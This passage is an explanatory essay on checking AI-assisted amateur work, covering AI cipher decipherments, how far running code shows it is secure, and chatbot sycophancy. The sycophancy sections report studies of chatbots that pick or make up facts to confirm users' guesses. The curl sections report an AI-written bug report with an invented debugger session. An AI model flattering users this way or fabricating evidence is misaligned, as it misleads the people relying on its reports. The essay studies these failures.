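A solution to an old cipher can be checked against the message itself almost as well as a kernel can check a proof, because when the message is long enough, only one key is likely to give a sensible reading. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1949 how long the message must be.

Take simple substitution, in which each letter of the alphabet always stands for one other letter. The cryptogram QXXZ could be "book", "feed", "seen" or "room", and nothing in it favours one over another. A longer message rules out more keys, because a key that works for the first word usually turns the next into nonsense. Shannon called the length at which the false readings run out the unicity distance:

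U = H(K)/D

H(K) measures the solver's uncertainty about the key in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. An alphabet of 26 letters has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible rearrangements, or 88.4 bits. D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how much of each letter a reader could have predicted. A letter picked at random carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 because the surrounding letters help predict it. D is therefore about 3.2 bits, and 88.4 divided by 3.2 is about 28 letters.

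The formula amounts to counting the wrong keys that would produce readable English. A wrong key has a chance of about 2 to the power −3.2n of doing so for a text of n letters, and there are 2 to the power 88.4 keys to try. The expected number of such wrong keys falls below one at 28 letters and is about one in a trillion at 40. The calculation treats sensible texts as if they were scattered at random among all strings of letters, so 28 is only a rough figure, but the expected number falls so quickly beyond that point that the imprecision hardly matters.

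It also explains why making many attempts does so little harm here. If a solver tries 600 cipher systems, the choice among them adds about nine bits of uncertainty, which three more letters of text offset. The same number of attempts overwhelmed the reviewer who passed one wrong proof in 20.

### Urquhart's 64 numbers

A nineteenth-century edition of *Logopandecteision* (1653), by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart, ends with two lines of 32 numbers each, called the Cyphral Distich. ScienceBlogs (2017) listed it among the top 50 unsolved encrypted messages. In August 2026, Geby Jaff of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to find an unsolved cipher and solve it. The model chose this one and had an answer after 44 minutes, without any help from Jaff.

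Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, explains the rule. Just before the numbers, the book prints 32 petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations. The first number in a line gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number gives the position of a word in the second petition, and so on. The initial letters of these words spell out the message. The first line gives "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second gives "make him the supreme ruler of this land". Each has exactly 32 letters, the two lines rhyme, and their message fits Urquhart's royalism.

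Someone using this rule has almost nothing to adjust, because the book determines the letter for every number. A wrong rule would do somewhat better than random letters, since the initial letters of English words have roughly the same mix of common and rare letters as English text. But even if each of the 64 letters counts for only 2 bits instead of 3.2, the chance that a given wrong rule would produce readable verse is about one in 10³⁸. If the model had tried a million rules before finding this one, the chance would still be about one in 10³². Jaff admits to one irregularity, where the count works only if the Latin phrase "hinc inde" is treated as a single word. The freedom to shift any one of the 64 positions by one word in either direction would offset only 7 of the 128 bits.

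Another piece of evidence predates the solution. ScienceBlogs (2019) reported that small numbers were the most common in another, longer cipher by Urquhart, the Cyphral Octastich, and less clearly in the distich. A writer who needs a T and takes the first word on the page that begins with it will write down mostly small numbers.

A dispute soon arose over whether the distich belonged in the book. After Schneier (2026) reported the result on his security blog in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, a reader quoted Wikipedia, according to which the British Library's 1653 copy lacks the numbers. Jaff had used an 1834 edition. A pseudonymous reader, kjfriedo, then reported that the National Library of Scotland's copy does contain the numbers, and concluded that copies of the same edition differ. In *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém* ("AI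 has apparently solved a 373-year-old cipher but opened a new bibliographical problem"), kjfriedo cites published photographs of the Scottish copy and confirms that the rule yields all 64 letters from the 1834 text. In November the codebreaker David Oranchak commented at Schneier on Security (2026) that both of the model's solutions appeared to be correct, but that he had been unable to trace the distich further back than 1834.

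The reading therefore looks secure, because readable verse is very strong evidence that the key is right. It is much weaker evidence of who wrote the prayer. The printing history rests largely on one reader's account, and the surviving copies still need to be compared. If the numbers turned out to be a later addition, they would still decipher to the same prayer, but Urquhart might not have written it.

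The octastich is less tidy. It has 285 numbers, and the model applied the first to page 1 of Urquhart's book *The Jewel*, the second to page 2, and so on. This produced another royalist poem, but with irregularities. Nine letters in the fifth line come out as CONERTHTO, every number from the 159th on applies to the page before the expected one, and 44 of the 275 readable positions are off by one to three words. If a solver could shift every number by up to three words in either direction, there would be seven letters to choose from at each position. That choice would use up 2.8 of the 3.2 bits of evidence that a letter of English provides. But 231 positions needed no shift, and recording which positions were shifted, and by how much, takes about one bit per letter on average, so around two thirds of the evidence survives. The pseudonymous reader also checked scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow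 and got the same nine puzzling letters, which suggests that the oddity is in the cipher or the book and not in a modern transcription. No full check of all 285 numbers against that copy has appeared yet.

An anonymous commenter has proposed reading the nine letters as "Conerth to", with Conerth as an old spelling of a family name. That may be right, but someone who allows any spelling of any surname from seventeenth-century Britain could probably find a reading for almost any nine letters.

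### When the solver has too much freedom

The Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, has attracted this kind of reading for more than a century. In 1921 the philosopher William Newbold claimed that the medieval friar Roger Bacon had written it and hidden Greek shorthand in tiny strokes of the pen. Newbold had to rearrange the letters to turn the shorthand into Latin. Ten years later the scholar John Manly argued that the method was so flexible that Newbold could find whatever he expected in the text. People still propose new solutions, and PuzzCulture's *Cracking the Cipher of “The Subtelty of Witches” Was Just the Beginning!* (2026) mentions a dubious one from self-described witches on TikTok.

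Shannon's formula shows what goes wrong if it takes account of choices that the solver makes afresh at each letter. Call this freedom F, in bits per letter. It reduces the evidence that each letter supplies:

U = H(K)/(D − F)

A solver might let each Voynich symbol stand for any of three letters, whichever suits the word, which adds 1.6 bits of freedom per letter. If the solver also treats the words as anagrams, a word of six different letters has 720 possible orders, which adds another 1.6 bits per letter. F is now 3.2, as large as D, so the unicity distance is infinite. More text does not help, because each new letter adds as much freedom as evidence. Even 200 pages of fluent medieval Latin would give the solver no more reason to believe the solution than the first line did.

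Such a solution feels like success to the person who produced it. Sentence after sentence makes sense, much as the land surveyor's formula gave the astronomers' figure once he had chosen k. A language model speeds up the work because it can search thousands of permitted readings for the one that sounds best, then explain why a herbalist might have written it.

Most real decipherments fall between Urquhart's rule and Newbold's anagrams. In *The Farnese letter*, Klee (2026) worked on a letter in digits that Cardinal Alessandro Farnese sent from Rome in 1542. In its key, 73 stands for d, 7 for n and 3 for m, and nothing marks where one code ends and the next begins. Even a solver with the right key therefore has to choose between readings, and Klee treats telling the writer's words from a plausible guess as a separate problem. These choices are still limited, because the same codes recur and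 must mean the same thing each time.

Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a letter from 1809, in which Napoleon's stepson Eugène wrote to Marshal Marmont on the emperor's orders. Six hours later Church had the text. In Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, he called the solution "mechanically testable", since a wrong key had essentially no chance of giving coherent and historically consistent output. This is a good argument for most of a long letter, but it is weaker for rare codes. Military ciphers of the time often had hundreds of numbers for syllables, words and names, and if a number for a town occurs only once, several towns may fit the sentence equally well. An amateur with good reason to trust the decipherment as a whole can therefore still have the wrong name for the place where the troops were to meet.

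### Which historical problems suit an amateur with a model

Church's letter was one of dozens of historical ciphers that people using general-purpose models solved in autumn 2026. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) describes a "turning point" in a field that had belonged to scholars and dedicated hobbyists. The failures are harder to count. Jaff had spent months asking other models to solve an important cipher and had got no verified solution. He had also told Fable 5.1 to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. In effect, he asked for a problem whose solution could be checked well, and this may have contributed as much to the reliability of the result as the model's skill did.

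In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) asks whether experts have already identified the problem, whether all the data are digitised and accessible, whether the problem suits what models are unusually good at, such as working across many languages, whether custom computer code would help, and whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. He considers the last question the most important, and suspects that clear tests are a key reason why models have advanced so fast in mathematics and not in the humanities. The first four questions mostly concern whether a model will find the answer. The last matters to an amateur in a different way, because without a clear test, a model that is better at finding answers is also better at finding attractive wrong ones.

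Breen lists codebreaking first among the kinds of problem that he thinks pass. One of his examples is a German army message of 10 July 1941, enciphered on the Enigma machine, which nobody had deciphered until GPT-6 Astra did. The model seems to have come across an announcement that archivists held related messages, some of them in plain German. Frode Weierud, a specialist in historical codes, confirmed that the archive references it gave were correct but could not work out how it had got at the files. Similarly, when Tao read the published summary of the model's reasoning for Price's proof, he found no mention of the function on which the whole argument depends. In both cases experts could confirm the result without knowing how the model had arrived at it.

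Breen's second kind of problem, tracing texts through translations, has a weaker check. He used GPT-6 Astra to identify a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin from a French book on alchemy. A reader of both languages can compare the two texts to see whether they match. Breen says only that nobody seems to have made the identification before, which is harder to establish.

He also asked the model about *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee and his medium Edward Kelley wrote down in the 1580s in a supposed language of angels. According to its analysis, the book contains no code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables, which grow more repetitive after a particular date, as if Kelley had become lazy. Breen finds this convincing because he already thought Kelley a charlatan. But the finding can't be checked in the way Urquhart's verse can.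 A readable message confirms the key that produced it, but a solver would fail to find one whether the book was meaningless or its cipher was too hard.

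## What running a program reveals and what it hides

A readable message can settle whether a decipherment is right, but no single run can show that a program is correct. One failure proves that the program has an error, but even a thousand successful runs don't prove that it has none. Running the program is still the main check in vibe coding. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) uses this term for making software by describing it in ordinary language, judging the result mainly by running it, and asking the model again when something goes wrong.

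### What a clean run proves

Running a program exposes some errors within seconds. If a bracket is missing, the program usually won't start. If it tries to open a file that doesn't exist, it stops with an error message, which the user can paste into the chat without understanding it. If the program finishes, the user can compare the output with what they expected, as the salon owner did with her two overlapping bookings. Coding agents, which are AI models that can edit files and run programs, now do much of this before the user sees anything, so the errors that reach an amateur are increasingly ones that running the program did not expose.

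Unlike a proof checker, which covers every case to which a theorem applies, a test run covers only one case. If a fault affects one booking in 1,000, the chance that none of n ordinary bookings triggers it is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90 percent after 100 bookings and 37 percent after 1,000. The owner would need about 3,000 bookings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Even this assumes that the test bookings resemble the ones to come. A monthly appointment that starts on 31 January has no matching date in February, and an owner who tests the app in April is unlikely to think of this case. Professional tests have similar gaps. The compiler for Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts, once mishandled lists that a program rebuilt from their own contents. The compiler's code stored the new length before copying the items, so a safety check that relied on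 the length let the program read and write past the end of the list. The fix was to copy the items first and then store the length. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that every functional test in the project would still pass if someone swapped the two steps back.

Other errors don't depend on what anyone types. The salon's app might keep its bookings in a file that the hosting company deletes whenever it restarts the server, and nothing will look wrong until the first restart. The code might also be so tangled that each new feature breaks an old one. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that adopted an AI coding agent. Development sped up for a while, but the code became more complex and stayed that way, and the added complexity was associated with slower work later. Finally, the app might solve the wrong problem,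 such as preventing double bookings when the salon is losing money because customers don't turn up.

### Customer records behind a working app

The salon's app still shows another customer's details to anyone who changes 212 to 213 in the address of a confirmation page. The server should look up booking 213 and then check that the person asking is the customer who made it, but the model's code leaves out that check.

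The owner cannot see the omission because the safe and unsafe versions of the app do the same thing whenever customers open their own pages. They differ only when someone asks for another person's booking, which an ordinary customer has no reason to do. A formula for updating odds shows what she can learn from a smooth day:

odds of safe after = odds of safe before × P(smooth day if safe) / P(smooth day if unsafe)

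The two probabilities are practically equal, so the fraction is effectively 1 and the odds don't change. After 10,000 successful bookings, she has no more reason to think the records are safe than she had on the first evening. Someone could copy 5,000 bookings in under an hour and a half with a short script that requests one page a second.

Now suppose a friend shows her the trick. She tells the model, it changes the code, and when she types 213 again she sees a notice that the booking is not hers. Repeating the failed test worked for the double booking because that fault was in what the calendar showed. But this time the model may have put the check in the browser, so that the server still sends booking 213 and the page just doesn't display it. Anyone could then read the record by opening a menu for programmers, found in most browsers, that shows everything a server has sent. Her test would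 miss this because it covers only what appears on the screen.

Experienced programmers make related mistakes. Home Assistant, a program that controls a house's lights, locks and heating, once published its error log at a web address that required no login. The page worked perfectly for the householder, but Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that anyone on the same network could read the whole log.

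### How often working code is insecure

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents write programs that work but are not secure. Their test, SusVibes, was first released in December 2025. They searched open-source Python projects for features that a programmer had written with a security flaw and later repaired. For each feature, they took the flawed version of the project, removed the feature, and asked an agent to write it from a description that did not mention the flaw. They then ran functional tests and security tests on the agent's code. The original flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, which the repaired code passed. Each of the 186 tasks had, on average, 67 functional tests and only three or four security tests.

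The agent with the best functional score, SWE-Agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57 percent of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. One of these was for Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django deliberately takes about the same time to reject a login whether or not the account exists. The agent's version immediately rejected logins for certain existing accounts, so an attacker could identify real usernames by timing the replies. Telling the agent which kind of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with working, secure code only to 15.1 percent.

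Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs an extended version with 200 tasks. It asks agents to follow good security practice and disqualifies solutions they looked up or memorised. The table combines the original result with scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and from Haynes.

| Agent and model | Date | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Source |
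|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | original test | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% | Endor Labs |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% | Endor Labs |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | Haynes |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | Haynes |

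Running a program reveals little about whether it is secure. In the spring 2026 results, two combinations had the same functional score, but one produced secure code more than twice as often, and a user who only ran the programs would have had no reason to prefer it. With Fable 5.1, 156 solutions worked and 67 of those were secure. An amateur can't review the code to find out which, and Haynes estimates that an engineer would need half an hour per solution, at a total cost of about $7,800, compared with $672 to generate the code.

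These percentages do not apply to everyday apps. Every task comes from a place where a human programmer had written insecure code, so the code is probably harder than average to write securely. For the same reason, the scores can't show whether models write less secure code than people do. But a solution counts as secure if it avoids the one flaw that the tests look for, and it may have others.

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated why working solutions turn out insecure by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on tasks where both had produced working solutions. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden risk, and it tended to stop once the functional tests passed. Planning for the risk and writing the protection were more closely linked to secure results than testing was, but these correlations don't prove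 what made the solutions secure.

They then trained the small model on examples of all three activities. Part of the further training used hints about the flaw in question. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving kinds of weakness absent from the training, the best version raised the share of secure solutions from 7.7 to 19.2 percent, though about four in five tasks still ended without one. Training only on finished secure solutions lowered the secure share on another set of 100 tasks from about 13 to 9 percent, which suggests that a model can copy secure code without learning what to look for.

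### Knowing about a risk without being able to check it

Vibe coders mostly know that working code can have hidden faults. In February 2026 Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 of them, split equally among people with no programming background, novices and professionals. The three groups gave similar answers to six statements about the quality of AI-generated code, including that such code looks correct but hides deeper problems.

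Professionals and people without a programming background differed more in how they handled errors. The non-programmers were more likely to ask the model again instead of tracking down an error themselves, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The only people who said they never check it were non-programmers.

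The survey measured what people say they do, which is weaker evidence than watching them look for planted errors. Someone who scrolls through code without following it may honestly report having checked it. Professionals were also not more careful in every respect, since the groups gave similar answers about running code unchecked and trusting code they did not fully understand. When the researchers accounted for how much people used AI and how much they coded without it, group membership no longer predicted the answers. People who coded more without AI reported checking more often, whichever group they identified with, and nearly half of the non-programmers never coded without AI.

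### When a script runs and the conclusion is false

About 40 percent of the people in the survey used vibe coding for data analysis or charts, including almost a third of the non-programmers. Running an analysis script shows whether it stops with an error, but doesn't test the claim about the world that the script is meant to support.

Suppose the salon owner wants to know whether text reminders reduce missed appointments. She gives a model her records of 800 bookings, and it writes a script that compares the 400 customers who got a reminder with the 400 who didn't. The script calculates that 6.5 percent of the first group and 15.5 percent of the second missed their appointments, and it draws a neat chart. The owner concludes that reminders prevent more than half of missed appointments.

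In fact they prevent none. The app can send reminders only to customers who have left a mobile number, and most of those are regulars. Regulars miss 5 percent of their appointments and new customers miss 20 percent, with or without a reminder:

| | Regulars | New customers | Missed appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 360, of whom 18 missed | 40, of whom 8 missed | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| No reminder | 120, of whom 6 missed | 280, of whom 56 missed | 62 of 400 (15.5%) |

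Every number in the script's output is correct, but the comparison is wrong. The owner would notice this only if she thought to separate regulars from new customers. A current model may well suggest doing so if she asks whether reminders work, but it is less likely to if she just asks for a chart of missed appointments with and without reminders.

An ordinary programming mistake would be no easier to spot. If the script skipped every row with an empty cell, it would print slightly different percentages that looked just as reasonable. She could tell that two customers in one chair was impossible, but she doesn't know what the percentages should be, because she ran the analysis to find out.

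She could still learn the truth by acting on her conclusion. If she collected every customer's number and sent them all reminders, the overall rate of missed appointments would stay at 11 percent. But to learn from this, she would have to compare it with the old overall rate, and the mix of customers would have to stay about the same over those months. If business shifted towards regulars in the meantime, the rate would fall and she would credit the reminders.

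### Bug reports that nobody had tested

A bug report is also a claim about software, and its author can send it without running anything. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, is installed on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine ones. By then many people were asking AI models to find flaws and sending in the answers. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 percent of that year's reports were worthless AI output and only about 5 percent described a real vulnerability.

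*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines an AI-written report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the model had made up the debugger session offered as proof. Running curl would have exposed all this, but the people who received the report had to do the checking. Three or four of them spent half an hour to three hours each on every report. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 working hours for every real flaw it finds this way. In Stenberg's view, many of the senders were not acting in bad faith and seemed to believe they were helping.

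The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the share of reports describing a real vulnerability was back to 15 or 16 percent, and that reports were arriving at about twice the previous year's rate. Removing the money may have discouraged the worst senders, but developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other programs told him they saw the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were the main cause. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI. Many reports now come with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of the job and now takes a prompt or two, so people who couldn't have tested their claims in 2025 can now include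 a test.

A reproducer shows that the fault exists, but not whether an attacker could use it, and AI reports are still often wrong about that. In November 2026 an automated service run by Anthropic sent curl a list of 45 "security vulnerabilities". *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The project had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the gap. Most of the reports were mislabelled, but 41 of the 45 described a real problem.

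The remaining report presented curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. An amateur maintaining a program like curl might have accepted the change, run the program, seen files transfer as usual and believed the program was now safer.

Some people who propose changes to curl may be in a similar position. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, suspects that contributors who paste in long AI-written explanations do so because they don't understand what their agent has produced. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals.

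### Who finds the remaining errors, and who pays

Over a few weeks of vibe coding, the salon owner may see dozens of faults fixed, which gives her good reason to believe that she and the model can fix the faults she can see. But she may also come to trust the whole app, including properties she has never tested. The surveyor could at least notice that nobody had tested his theory of dark energy. The owner has tested her app every day, so she will find it harder to notice that a test is missing. This fits research that Fawzy and colleagues cite, in which users rated AI-generated code as more secure than it was. They know of no study that measures how this overestimate varies with experience.

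Many errors in software eventually surface if enough people use it. A customer who arrives to find someone else in the chair will complain to the owner. But Stenberg observes that AI tools tend to find bugs in curl that no user ever ran into. Many of these, which he calls theoretical, are unlikely to matter in practice. The others are the kind that only someone looking for a weakness would find.

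Curl also shows how long such errors can last. It has billions of indirect users, and few programs have had as much expert scrutiny. Even so, Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that engineers at the security company Aisle, using AI tools, found 35 vulnerabilities in about a year. One of them, which AISLE (2026) announced in June, was the oldest security flaw ever reported in curl. In late August, AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI found nothing more to report. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Aisle's own system then found six more vulnerabilities within days. Aisle has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the six published flaws show that code can still have vulnerabilities when a scan finds none.

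Errors discovered late often harm people who didn't make them. In curl's case, much of the burden falls on the maintainers. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg as writing that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. If a thief copies the salon's records, its customers may get convincing messages that mention a real appointment and ask for a deposit, and never learn where the sender got the details. The owner may not find out about the theft either, since the thief has no reason to tell her and the app keeps taking bookings.

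She could have a current AI tool inspect the app before anyone uses it, and it would have a good chance of finding the missing check. But she might receive a list like the one Anthropic's service sent to curl, with five real vulnerabilities among the 45 reported and one recommendation that would make things worse. Curl's maintainers worked through their list over several days, whereas she would probably have to ask the model which findings were real.

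## When the AI's agreement takes the place of evidence

The salon owner can ask the model which of the reported flaws are real, and the surveyor can ask whether his theory of dark energy looks promising, but they learn nothing from a reply that would have been the same either way. Two papers from early 2026 work out what happens when people treat such replies as evidence. Both assume that users reason flawlessly from what they think they are seeing, so the resulting errors don't come from carelessness or vanity.

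### Examples that fit whatever the user guessed

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as biased sampling. A user tells a chatbot their guess about how the world works, hoping for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and give an example from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one gives an example of the kind that would turn up if the guess were right. The user doesn't know this and treats the example as if it had come from the world.

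Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them, which is that any three even numbers will do. Each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the numbers must go up by two and a 40 percent chance that they only have to be even. When a chatbot asks for a guess, 60 people say that the numbers go up by two and 40 say that they only have to be even. The chatbot then gives everyone a new example that fits their guess. The 60 see triples like 8-10-12. If one in ten even triples goes up by two, four of the other 40 also see one of those. The remaining 36 see something like 2-8-14 and learn that the numbers need not go up by two.

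By the rules of probability, the 64 people who saw numbers going up by two should now be about 94 percent sure of the wrong rule. The other 36 know that it is wrong. Average confidence in the wrong rule across all 100 is still 60 percent, so the group is no closer to the truth, although each person has become more certain of their own answer. After many more rounds, about 60 people will be certain of the wrong rule and 40 of the right one. A chatbot that ignored the guesses would, on the first try, have shown 90 of the 100 a triple that ruled out the wrong rule.

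Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses, as long as people state their guesses in proportion to how likely they find them:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here p(h | d₀) is a person's belief in hypothesis h given what they already knew, d₁ is the chatbot's example, and E is the average over the guesses people might state and the examples they might get. The average belief does not change, but each person's belief concentrates around the guess they happened to state.

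The chatbot does all this without saying anything false, since 8-10-12 does obey the true rule. Du and colleagues likewise note that a sycophantic reply may be factually accurate, so checking its facts will not always expose it. If the surveyor asks for other physics results that link the energy in a region to its size, the model can list several, and he can confirm each one in a textbook without learning that his w is wrong.

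### What 557 people learned from a chatbot

The number game comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who used it in 1960 with a different rule. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play it online with GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then gave them another triple, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, and every triple fit it. The groups differed only in the chatbot's instructions.

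| Triples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1, free to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot, and they were much less confident. The default chatbot was not told to agree with users, but its users did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was told to praise people and make them feel intelligent but not told which triples to choose, 11.8 percent found the rule. Praise alone therefore seems to have done less harm than the choice of examples.

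Triples chosen to contradict the guess helped only half as many people as random ones did, possibly because 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but suggests "goes up in equal steps", so people swapped one narrow rule for another. Random triples had no connection with the guess.

Some of these comparisons are firmer than others. The researchers predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming triples than with contradicting ones, but the gap between 8.4 and 14.1 percent could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The fivefold gap between random triples and the default chatbot is far too large to be chance, though it comes from an unplanned analysis. They also report that the default and confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent in how many people found the rule. Their test was easy to pass because it allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's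 success rate. The differences in confidence are much clearer.

Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1 percent of the group with random triples giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This makes the fall of 56.8 points less exact, but it probably doesn't explain the difference in discovery. Even if 16 percent of the random group had also left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25 percent. Some may have left because they disliked seeing their guesses keep failing. If so, amateurs who can choose their chatbot may abandon the ones they would learn most from.

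The game took about five minutes and nobody had much at stake. A retired man who has spent a year on a theory has stronger beliefs and more reason to defend them, and the experiment can't show whether the effect would be larger or smaller for him.

### A simulated conversation of 100 rounds

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations about a claim that is either true or false. Each round has four steps:

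1. The user states an opinion, in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70 percent sure of a claim speaks in its favour seven times out of ten.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it correctly. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion it has just heard, and makes something up if necessary.
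4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each user starts out 50 percent sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how many users ever became 99 percent sure. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The rate rose with sycophancy, and was measurably higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became sure of the falsehood, because users received no information from the outside world and ended up wherever their first opinions happened to lead.

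The simulated chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, without trying to persuade them of anything. The user becomes a little surer and repeats the opinion more often, and the chatbot supports it again. To isolate this loop, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled people too, but less often at every level, because its made-up claims pointed in both directions and tended to cancel out.

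Stopping the chatbot from making things up lowered the rate in the simulation, but not to that of an impartial chatbot. The arithmetic of step 2 shows why. The chance that at least one of two facts points the wrong way is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 percent, so a chatbot that tells only the truth can still find support for a false opinion that often. An impartial one would supply it 40 percent of the time. Truthfulness helps because the chatbot can support a true opinion more often, 84 percent of the time. But if it had five facts to choose from, it could support the false opinion 92 percent of the time and the true one 99 percent. A large literature with mixed results, like the one on dark energy, gives a selective chatbot many facts to choose from.

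Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out both how often it is and whether the claim is true. Far fewer of these users became sure of the falsehood. When most replies were sycophantic, the users easily spotted the pattern, learned to ignore the chatbot and stayed undecided. When 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, the warned users were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Many of the replies they got contained real information, so they would have been wrong to ignore them all, and a run of flattering replies can look like a run of good evidence.

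The two remedies together worked less well than the warning alone. Warned users were more likely to be misled by a chatbot that told only the truth than by one that made things up, probably because omitted facts are harder to notice than invented ones. Real people may also enjoy praise they see through. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people who knew it was insincere.

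### Twelve agreeing replies and one failed test

The same numbers show how well a single check can compete with a conversation. A fact that turns up with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false multiplies the odds on the claim by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. Suppose the surveyor starts at 50 percent, which is odds of 1 to 1, and the model gives him 12 agreeing replies that he takes at face value. His odds are now

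1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1

so he is more than 99 percent sure. His theory is no more likely to be true than when he started, because the model would have agreed anyway.

He now tests his theory by having a program calculate how the universe would expand if it were true, then comparing the result with measurements of distant supernovae. Suppose this test catches 99 percent of false theories, and his theory fails. How much his confidence should fall depends on how often a true theory would also fail. With well-tested software, that might happen once in 1,000 times. The failure then multiplies his odds by 0.001/0.99, and his confidence falls from over 99 percent to about 12 percent. If he and the model wrote the program last week, a true theory might fail 5 percent of the time because of a bug. His odds are then multiplied by 0.05/0.99, and he is still about 87 percent sure.

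| | True theories fail 0.1% of the time | True theories fail 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after 12 agreeing replies and a failed test | 12% | 87% |
| Belief after the failed test alone | 0.1% | 5% |
| Further agreeing replies needed to pass 99% again | 17 | 7 |

Both versions of the test catch the same share of false theories and both could take one evening, but only the more reliable one changes his mind. After the less reliable one, he is still 87 percent confident in his theory, so he can reasonably suspect a bug in the program and will ask the model to look for it. Without the model's 12 replies, the less reliable test would have been enough, because it lowers the confidence of someone who starts at 50 percent to 5 percent.

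Quick feedback also matters because a sycophantic model's replies depend on what the user says. If the replies were fixed in advance, the final odds would be the same whether the theory failed before or after them, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. But a surveyor whose theory fails on the first evening is 95 percent sure that it is wrong and says so, and the model agrees. If the theory fails after 12 agreeing replies, he still presents it as probably right, and the model helps him rescue it.

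Chandra and colleagues chose their probabilities arbitrarily, and someone who has heard the same praise ten times may give the eleventh less weight. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Even if each agreeing reply multiplied the odds by only 1.05, 95 replies would raise confidence above 99 percent, and some amateurs exchange thousands of messages with a model.

### Allan Brooks and the theory that numbers change

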